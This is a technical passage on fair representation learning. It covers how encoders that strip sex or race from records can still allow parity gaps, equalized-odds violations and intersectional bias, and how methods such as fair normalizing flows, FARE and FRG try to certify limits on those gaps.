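Suppose half of all patients are over 60, and a condition affects 55% of the older patients and 45% of the younger ones. The full record includes a test result that reveals the condition exactly, so an ordinary model is always right and has a parity gap of 10 points.

An encoder trained on a different label has dropped the test result and nearly all information about age. Its code is a single bit, which is 1 for 65% of the older patients and 35% of the younger ones. The bit is related to the condition only through age, and it leaks only 0.07 bits about age. The condition affects 51.5% of patients whose bit is 1 and 48.5% of the rest, so the vendor's most accurate rule is to predict the condition for everyone whose bit is 1. This rule has an accuracy of 51.5% and a parity gap of 30 points, three times the ordinary model's.

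The limit from total variation distance still holds, so no vendor can produce a gap above 30 points from this code. But with the useful information removed, the vendor's model can use only the remaining trace of age.

Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021) argue in *Fair Representation* that such cases matter less because nobody would deploy such an inaccurate predictor. That seems right for this extreme example, but the argument is less reassuring for a code that keeps a few useful features, because a vendor could use it to build a moderately accurate model with a large gap.

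Their own experiments include a case like this for the variational fair autoencoder. They used photographs of an object mounted on a robot arm, with the object's colour as $s$. The labels were the object's shape, its size and the background colour. None of these was related to the object's colour, so an accurate predictor would have no parity gap. Because the producer wasn't supposed to know the tasks, they replaced the label loss in the existing methods with reconstruction. The table gives balanced accuracies, so guessing scores 50%, and gaps in percentage points.

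| Code | Probe for object colour | Shape: accuracy / gap | Size: accuracy / gap | Background: accuracy / gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 93.5% | 80.4% / 5.3 | 80.5% / 9.4 | 98.6% / 1.8 |
| Variational fair autoencoder | 83.6% | 66.8% / 12.2 | 71.5% / 16.0 | 82.1% / 1.2 |
| Flexibly Fair VAE | 95.8% | 67.1% / 2.6 | 68.4% / 2.2 | 68.6% / 1.4 |
| Shen and colleagues' method | 50.7% | 84.6% / 0.6 | 86.8% / 0.9 | 96.1% / 0.2 |

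The variational fair autoencoder removed some information about colour but also a lot of information about shape and size, and the parity gaps for those two labels roughly doubled. Shen and colleagues' own method also combines reconstruction with an MMD penalty, so that combination does not explain the failure. Their method differs in using a kernel that mixes Gaussian kernels of many bandwidths, and in adjusting the penalty's weight until the estimated MMD is about zero. Either difference could explain the better result. As in other comparisons run by the inventors of a rival method, the older models may not have had the best settings.

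### Reconstruction in place of a label

An encoder trained to reconstruct the whole record is penalized for discarding information, even if no known task needs it. Pouget and colleagues tested whether this helps by retraining three of their methods with a reconstruction loss in place of the label loss.

Adding a reconstruction loss significantly improved FARE on labels weakly related or unrelated to the original training label, but made it worse on closely related ones. The gains were small for sIPM-LFR and for Moyer and colleagues' method, which becomes an autoencoder with this loss. Both improved slightly on some labels, such as weeks worked, but their codes were still not useful for others, such as miscellaneous conditions. This isn't surprising, because a reconstruction loss weights each column by how much it adds to the reconstruction error, and the columns that matter to a particular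 vendor may add little.

With reconstruction, FARE also lost its main advantage, its fairness guarantee. FARE's codes are the leaves of a decision tree. The method generally can't compute the guarantee with more than 200 leaves, and the reconstruction version used up to 12,800.

Pouget and colleagues suggest that combining both losses might work best. They did not test the 2015 fair autoencoder, which combines the two.

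### Parity without equalized odds

Even a code with no leakage can lead to decisions that violate equalized odds. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women would repay. A one-bit code is 1 for 50 men, all of whom would repay, and for 50 women, 40 of whom would repay. The code is independent of sex because it is 1 for half of each group. If the lender approves everyone with a 1, it approves all 40 women who would repay but only 50 of the 60 men who would, which violates equalized odds.

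| | Would repay | Approved | Approved among those who would repay | Approved among those who would not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60 | 50 | 83% | 0% |
| Women | 40 | 50 | 100% | 17% |

The lender makes 10 errors in each group, the fewest possible under parity. But it refuses one in six of the men who would repay and none of the women who would.

Equal base rates don't prevent the problem either. Suppose half of each sex would repay a loan, and a bit is 1 for men who would repay and for women who wouldn't, and 0 for everyone else. The bit is independent of sex, but a lender that approves applicants with a 1 approves every man who would repay and no woman who would. Shen and colleagues' robot-arm experiment produced a milder version of this problem. When classifiers predicted background colour from the Flexibly Fair VAE's codes, the parity gap was 1.4 points, but the true positive rates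 differed by 23 points and the false positive rates by 25.

Matching the codes within each label would solve this for one task, but not for several. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, consider two different labels in the same population, at least one of which has unequal base rates. They prove that no code can both allow perfect prediction of the two labels and guarantee equalized odds for every vendor on both tasks. If the code determines both labels, a vendor can use a perfect prediction of one as its decision about the other. This satisfies equalized odds in both directions only if the groups have equal base rates for both labels. (The proof overlooks labels that are exact opposites, but these are really the same task.)

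The theorem assumes perfect accuracy and protection against every vendor, including malicious ones. Shen and colleagues relax these assumptions and bound the equalized odds gaps using two quantities, the distance between the groups' codes and how well the codes separate people with different labels. If a code is nearly independent of $s$ and predicts a label nearly perfectly, the gaps for that label must be small, even if the producer never saw that label. On real data the bound can be too loose to help. For their cleanest codes on Adult, it allowed a difference of 100 points in true positive rates, while the measured difference was 3.8. The bound also relies on a probe to measure leakage, so a weak probe can make it too low.

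*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses a pretrained model to produce codes for each task without fitting a new encoder, instead of using one code for everything. The codes are meant to be independent of $s$ among people with the same label. The trade-offs were competitive with those of older methods, but the reported comparison used the same income label with three different sensitive attributes, so it provides little evidence about new labels.

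### Sex and race together

A producer may remove sex and race from a code one at a time and still leave their combination in it. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) describe four equally large groups and a classifier that gives a positive answer only to Black men and white women.

| Positive predictions | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
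| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Parity can hold exactly for sex and for race even when Black women and white men never get a positive prediction. A code that stores this prediction as one bit would pass every probe for sex or race because it contains no information about either attribute alone, yet it contains a full bit about the two together. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard learning methods to real data.

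The obvious remedy is to treat each combination of protected attributes as one value of a single attribute, as *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) does for classifiers. Creager and colleagues pursue the same goal by dropping several sensitive variables at once. But the number of groups grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups, so even if the groups were all the same size, the Adult dataset would have only 44 people in each. If a quarter of the people in a group got positive predictions, the standard error of that group's rate would be about 6.5 percentage points.

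Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, show when it is enough to check each attribute separately. If the attributes are independent, both in the whole population and among people with the same prediction, the ratios between groups multiply. For example, if women's approval rate is 90% of men's and Black applicants' rate is 90% of white applicants', then Black women's rate is 81% of white men's. Kearns and colleagues' classifier violates the second condition, because anyone who knows a person's prediction and race can work out their sex. Molina and Loiseau say real data almost never satisfy these conditions exactly, and they provide looser bounds for other cases.

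### When the population changes

A producer can make the codes independent of $s$ only in the population it has data on. In the working-hours example, the encoder subtracts the group averages of 42 hours for men and 36 for women. Suppose hours follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 in each group, and a vendor operates in a region where men average 40 hours and women 38. The encoder still subtracts the old averages, so men's codes average −2 and women's +2. If the vendor approves everyone with a code above zero, it would approve 50% of each group in the original population, but 43% of men and 57% of women in the new region.

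Lechner and colleagues prove that no useful code can guarantee parity in every population. For any rule that doesn't treat everyone alike, some people in one group get a "yes" and some people in the other get a "no". In a population made up of only these two kinds of people, the parity gap is 100 points. Such an extreme population is unlikely, so we can't use the theorem to predict how much parity will change in practice.

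One of their illustrations is misleading. It contrasts a training set of 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from another with a bank branch that has 80 and 37 applicants. Different group sizes don't break parity by themselves, because parity compares rates, and a rule can approve 30% of each group whatever their sizes. Parity can break if the branch's applicants within a group differ from those in the training data. But in a branch this small, the measured gap in approval rates would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 9 points even if the codes were independent of $s$.

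Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study a more ordinary change, in which base rates move but people with the same label and the same $s$ look as they did before. In the loan table above, suppose a recession lowers the share of men who would repay from 60% to 50% but doesn't affect women. The same rule now approves 42% of men (83% of the half who would repay) and still approves 50% of women, creating an 8-point gap. The true and false positive rates haven't changed, so a rule that satisfied equalized odds before this kind of change would still do so afterwards. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a rule keeps parity only if the predictor is uninformative or the two base rates change in one particular proportion, which in this example means by the same number of points.

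The same reasoning applies to the codes themselves. If a group's base rate changes from $b$ to $b'$, the total variation distance between its old and new code distributions is

$$|b'-b|\;d_{TV}\big(q(z\mid s,y=1),\,q(z\mid s,y=0)\big).$$

The better a code separates people with different labels, the more its distribution shifts when base rates change, so the distribution of a code that contains almost no information hardly shifts.

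Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, bound how much fairness can worsen by assuming that the population changes by no more than a known amount. They show that income classifiers trained on US states' 2014 census data can have larger parity gaps and lower accuracy when reused on 2018 data. The triangle inequality gives a simple bound of this kind for codes. If the groups' code distributions were at most 3 points apart in total variation distance and each has since moved by at most 5 points, no vendor's parity gap can exceed 3 + 5 + 5 = 13 points.

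A change of population can also favour removal, as Jones and colleagues found with blurred X-rays. For new tasks, Oneto, Donini and colleagues (2020) give a positive result in *Learning Fair and Transferable Representations*. They train one linear code on many tasks and require the groups' mean codes to match on each. If future tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, the expected squared difference between the groups' mean codes on a new task exceeds the average on the training tasks by at most an amount that shrinks as the number of training tasks grows. But this bound is informative only with many tasks. For records with ten features and 95% confidence, its first term alone exceeds the largest possible difference unless there are more than about 230 training tasks. The method also matches only the means, so a vendor could still exploit differences in the spread of the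 groups' codes.

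## Can a cleaned code come with a guarantee?

A useful guarantee would be that no vendor, whatever model it trains on the codes, can produce a demographic parity gap above, say, 10 percentage points. A producer can prove such a limit if its encoder assigns everyone to one of a few cells, because the producer can then count the men and women in each cell. For continuous codes like those of a variational autoencoder, the existing guarantees depend on assumptions that are hard to check.

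### The worst vendor is the best probe

Suppose a vendor gives a person with code $z$ a positive decision with probability $h(z)$. The parity gap is then

$$\Delta_{DP}=\left|\int h(z)\,\big[q(z\mid s=0)-q(z\mid s=1)\big]\,dz\right|.$$

A vendor who knew the distribution of codes in each group could maximize the gap by approving exactly the codes that are more common in group 0. The gap would then equal the total variation distance $d_{TV}$ between the two distributions, which no vendor can exceed.

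The same rule is also the best possible probe, which guesses whichever group makes the code more likely. Let $A$ be the set of codes that are more common in group 0. The probe's balanced accuracy is

$$b^*=\tfrac12\big[P(A\mid s=0)+1-P(A\mid s=1)\big]=\tfrac12(1+d_{TV}),$$

and therefore

$$\max_h\Delta_{DP}=d_{TV}=2b^*-1.$$

When the groups are the same size, balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy, so if the best possible probe is right 55% of the time, no vendor's gap can exceed 10 points. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, prove the inequality by treating a vendor's decisions as guesses about $s$, which can't be more accurate than the best probe's guesses.

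Mutual information gives a weaker limit. For equal groups, $I(z;s)$ is the average divergence of each group's codes from the mixture of the two, and each group lies at a distance of $d_{TV}/2$ from that mixture. Pinsker's inequality states that a divergence in nats is at least twice the squared total variation distance, so

$$I(z;s)\ge 2\Big(\frac{d_{TV}}{2}\Big)^2,\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \Delta_{DP}\le\sqrt{2\,I(z;s)}.$$

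A leakage of 0.02 nats therefore still allows a gap of 20 points. For example, a one-bit code that is 1 for 60% of men and 40% of women has this gap and leaks 0.0201 nats. Another code might reveal the sex of 2.9% of people with certainty and nothing about the rest. It also leaks 0.02 nats, but no vendor could get a gap above 2.9 points from it. A limit based on leakage alone has to cover both codes, so it can't be lower than about 20 points.

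If one group makes up a share $p$ of the population, the limit becomes $\sqrt{I(z;s)/(2p(1-p))}$. For a group with a 3% share, 0.02 nats allows a gap of up to 59 points.

### Why a trained probe can't certify a code

A trained probe's balanced accuracy $b$ is at most $b^*$, so $2b-1$ is a lower limit on the worst gap. A score of 55% proves that some vendor could produce a gap of 10 points, but it doesn't rule out a larger one. A confidence interval around the 55% doesn't rule that out either, because it covers only the error in measuring this probe.

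Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) show in *Fair Normalizing Flows* that training against a probe can be unreliable even on an easy problem. They drew two groups of points in the plane as mirror images of each other. Reversing the signs of one group's coordinates makes the groups identical and leaves the label almost perfectly predictable. Adversarial training from 100 random starts rarely found a code that hid the group completely.

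Estimating the distance directly from a sample fails too. *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009) explains that no estimator of total variation distance is consistent for all distributions. With continuous codes, no two people in a sample share a code, so a rule that memorises the sample separates the groups perfectly, even if their codes have the same distribution. Real differences can also be very fine. In the working-hours example, a weight of 5.9 instead of 6 gave women whole-number codes and men fractional ones.

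*FARE* lists five requirements for a practical certificate. It must hold with high probability for the dataset the producer has, account for that dataset's limited size, assume nothing about the data's distribution or the vendor's model, and give a limit below 100 points on real data. Each earlier method fails to meet at least one of these. For example, Shen and colleagues replace the total variation distance with an estimated MMD. Feng and colleagues' limit covers only probes whose answers change gradually, but the best probe's answers can change abruptly.

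### Fair normalizing flows

Balunović and colleagues use two reversible networks as encoders, $f_0$ for one group and $f_1$ for the other. Every code then corresponds to exactly one possible record in each group. If the producer knows how common each record is, it can calculate how common each code is:

$$q(z\mid s)=p\big(f_s^{-1}(z)\mid s\big)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial f_s^{-1}(z)}{\partial z}\right|$$

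The determinant corrects for how the network stretches or squeezes the space. With both densities available, the producer can write down the best possible probe instead of training one, and measure its accuracy on a large sample.

The theorem that one-to-one networks can't remove information doesn't apply here, because a man and a woman with different records can share a code. This is clearest with categorical data. Suppose there are three kinds of record, which make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the men and 20%, 25% and 55% of the women. The groups are 35 points apart. The method ranks the kinds of record by frequency within each group and gives those with the same rank the same code. The codes then make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the men and 55%, 25% and 20% of the women, so the groups are only 5 points apart. Balunović and colleagues prove that no other reversible pairing brings the groups closer.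 Since this can pair people with different labels, they also use a version that ranks records separately within each predicted label, and they choose between the two at random to trade accuracy against fairness.

One experiment compared the method with three adversarial ones on the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute $s$. The new probes were larger than those used in training, or received the codes after simple preprocessing.

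| Method | Label accuracy | Probe of the kind used in training | New probe | Limit for any probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Forgetting | 86.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | none |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 85.9% | 50.0% | 85.2% | none |
| LAFTR | 86.1% | 72.1% | 84.6% | none |
| Fair normalizing flows | 84.4% | not applicable | 59.6% | 61.1% |

A limit of 61.1% allows a parity gap of 22.2 points. That is larger than the 18.9-point gap Zhao and Gordon's ordinary network had on Adult, although the guarantee also covers vendors who try to discriminate.

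The limit is only as accurate as the input densities, which the producer normally has to estimate. If the estimates are off, the true distance can exceed the calculated one by as much as the sum of the two groups' errors in total variation. Nobody can measure those errors without further assumptions, so the producer faces the original problem again, now for records instead of codes. Balunović and colleagues found that trained probes stayed below the calculated limits on real data, which is reassuring, but the certificate was supposed to replace this kind of evidence. Balunović and colleagues also suggest that regulators could set rules for density estimation.

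The method also needs each person's $s$ to choose the encoder, and it works best with few columns. To make the densities easier to estimate, Balunović and colleagues kept seven columns of Adult, dropping age and working hours among others. Before any fairness training, dropping columns lowered a neural network's accuracy only from 85.0% to 84.4% on Adult, but from 80.1% to 76.1% on Heritage Health.

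### Counting people in cells

*FARE* avoids density estimation by allowing only $k$ different codes, one for each leaf of its decision tree. In one tree with six leaves, a single leaf contains all the graduates older than 24 who work in management, business or science. The training criterion rewards splits that separate people by label and penalises splits that separate them by $s$.

Since many people share each code, the best probe's balanced accuracy becomes a sum that the producer can estimate by counting:

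$$b^*=\sum_{i=1}^{k}P(z_i)\,\max\left(\frac{P(s=0\mid z_i)}{2P(s=0)},\;\frac{P(s=1\mid z_i)}{2P(s=1)}\right)$$

The certificate replaces each unknown quantity with a cautious estimate, and the chances of error add up to 5%.

1. The program bounds the groups' population shares from the training data, with a 0.5% chance of error. It uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion.
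2. On people not used to build the tree, it bounds each group's share in every cell with the same kind of interval. The $k$ cells split a 4% chance of error between them.
3. On a further set of people, it averages the resulting limits and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, with a 0.5% chance of error. This gives an upper limit $S$ on $b^*$, and the certificate is $2S-1$.

Cells with few people make the certificate loose. Suppose each of 50 cells has equal numbers of men and women in the sample. The second step alone then gives a certificate of about 33 points with 100 people per cell, 11 points with 1,000, and 3 points with 10,000.

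The table shows results for predicting income from Californian census data, where always guessing the same outcome is right 64% of the time. Each entry gives the accuracy, followed by the measured parity gap and the certificate in percentage points.

| Cells allowed | Tree tuned for fairness | Tree tuned for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73.5% / 0.1 / 2.8 | 78.6% / 8.1 / 13.8 |
| 8 | 77.3% / 0.7 / 4.1 | 80.2% / 8.0 / 16.3 |
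| 50 | 77.7% / 0.4 / 8.2 | 81.2% / 5.8 / 30.3 |

On Heritage Health, a classifier trained on one code had an accuracy of 79.3% and a measured gap of 26.2 points, and the code's certificate was 39.1 points. The researchers trained 24 more classifiers on the same code, half for accuracy alone and half to be as unfair as possible. Some of those trained for accuracy had larger gaps than the original classifier, but all 24 gaps were below the certificate.

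The guarantee requires a coarse code. Even one with 200 cells, the most tried, can hold at most 7.6 bits about a person. In tests that reused codes for new health labels and kept the measured gap to 5 points or less, the certified limits ranged from 12 to 57 points. The 95% confidence also applies to only a single encoder. A producer who certifies 100 trees on the same people and publishes the one with the lowest limit would have to divide the 5% chance of error by 100.

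The counting procedure works for any encoder with a finite set of codes. A producer could therefore sort a variational autoencoder's mean codes into clusters, release only each person's cluster, and certify the result. The clusters would have to be fair as well as few in number, because when the researchers clustered the original records without regard to $s$, both the measured gaps and the certificates were much worse than the tree's.

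### A variational encoder that has to pass a test

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents FRG, a framework that lets the user choose the largest acceptable gap $\varepsilon$ and the acceptable chance of error $\delta$. FRG either returns an encoder or reports "No Solution Found".

1. The program sets aside 10% of the training data for a final test.
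2. On the other 90%, it trains a conditional variational autoencoder, whose encoder and decoder both receive $s$. It maximises the ELBO subject to a limit on the gap that it expects the final test to find. To allow for overfitting, it doubles its estimate of the excess over $\varepsilon$.
3. It freezes the encoder and trains an adversary to predict $s$ from the codes.
4. It applies the adversary to the people set aside, pairs members of the two groups, and uses Student's t-test to calculate a confidence interval for the difference in the adversary's predictions.
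5. If the whole interval lies within $\varepsilon$ of zero, the program returns the encoder. If not, it stops, because testing one candidate after another on the same people would eventually let an unfair encoder through by luck.

The proof assumes independent data, enough people for the t-test, and an optimal adversary. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their trained network only approximates the optimal adversary. The confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not for a weak adversary, so this guarantee, unlike the cell-counting certificate, depends on how close the network comes to optimal.

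Group sizes make this assumption more demanding. Luo and colleagues show that the parity gap equals $|\mathrm{Cov}(\hat y,s)|/\mathrm{Var}(s)$, so the optimal adversary maximises covariance, not accuracy, but they train theirs with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. Like the accuracy-based probes discussed earlier, such an adversary could predict "man" for everyone in Adult even if some vendor could produce a gap of about 50 points. The measured gap and its sampling error would then both be zero, so the code would pass any test. The test would be much harder to pass with an adversary whose predictions were evenly split. With about 800 women among the people set aside, sampling error alone would add up to 4 points, which is the strictest $\varepsilon$ in their main Adult experiment.

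The guarantee counts "No Solution Found" as a success, so the chance of error is measured over all runs, including those that return no encoder. With $\delta=0.1$, an algorithm that returned an encoder in only 10% of runs could satisfy the guarantee even if every encoder it returned was unfair. This matters little in the experiments, where FRG returned an encoder in at least 90% of runs.

Luo and colleagues trained FRG and six other methods on 20 random training sets for each setting, using Adult, Heritage Health and Californian income data. FRG kept the measured gap within $\varepsilon$ in at least 90% of runs, including when the vendor's task was to predict $s$. Song and colleagues' variational method often exceeded the limit on test data after meeting it on validation data. Moyer and colleagues' method usually stayed within the limit when predicting the main labels on Adult and Heritage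 Health, but its predictions were less accurate than FRG's, especially at small $\varepsilon$. It exceeded the limit more often when the task was to predict $s$. The comparison didn't include the 2015 fair autoencoder with its MMD penalty.

*FARE* also stayed within the limits, but Luo and colleagues criticise its certificates for often being several times larger than $\varepsilon$. The two sets of numbers are not equivalent, because one covers every possible vendor and the other depends on the adversary being as good as any vendor.

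Strict limits left little useful information in the codes. With $\varepsilon=0.035$ and $\delta=0.01$ on Adult, the best setting gave an AUC of only 0.59 for predicting income. More cautious settings gave 0.50, the same as random guessing, and less cautious ones yielded no solution.

They also tested a version that limits mutual information instead of using an adversary. It uses a formula from Gupta and colleagues, which requires leakage below 0.0044 nats to guarantee a gap of at most 20 points on Adult. That is about four times stricter than necessary, because the formula bounds the gap by a distance that runs from 0 to 2, when the gap can be at most half that distance. The limit derived above gives 0.018 nats. Even with that limit, the code would still be almost empty, because the method measures leakage by Song and colleagues' loosest upper bound, which would have to stay below 0.018 nats.

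### What a certificate leaves open

A limit on the difference between groups' selection rates gives little protection when few people are selected. With a certificate of 8.2 points, an employer could interview 5% of the men and none of the women. US employment regulators use a ratio instead. A group's hiring rate should be at least 80% of another's.

Parity certificates don't cover equalized odds either. Balunović and colleagues state that the distance between the groups' codes limits violations of both parity and equalized odds, but they cite a result by Madras and colleagues that compares the groups separately within each value of the label. The earlier loan examples showed that overall independence from $s$ doesn't ensure equalized odds. A producer can run the cell-counting procedure or FRG's test within each value of the label, but the producer then needs the label in advance, and the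 certificate covers only that label. On Heritage Health, the cell-counting certificates for equalized odds became much looser as accuracy rose.

Each certificate also applies to only one attribute, so a guarantee for sex doesn't limit the gap between racial groups, or between Black women and white men. Certifying an attribute with several values requires comparing every pair of groups and dividing the allowed chance of error among the comparisons. The limits therefore get looser as the number of groups grows and each group gets smaller.

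A certificate also doesn't cover codes that a vendor combines with other data. Suppose half of each sex own their homes, and a one-bit code is 1 for men who own and women who rent, and 0 for everyone else. The code is independent of sex, so its certificate could be close to zero. But a bank that knows who owns a home can work out everyone's sex from the code.

Finally, a certificate holds only for the population the data came from. Changes in $x$ within a group can invalidate it, but a changed label can't, because the limit covers every possible label. If the set of cells is finite, the producer can update the certificate without retraining the encoder by counting how many people from a new sample fall in each cell.
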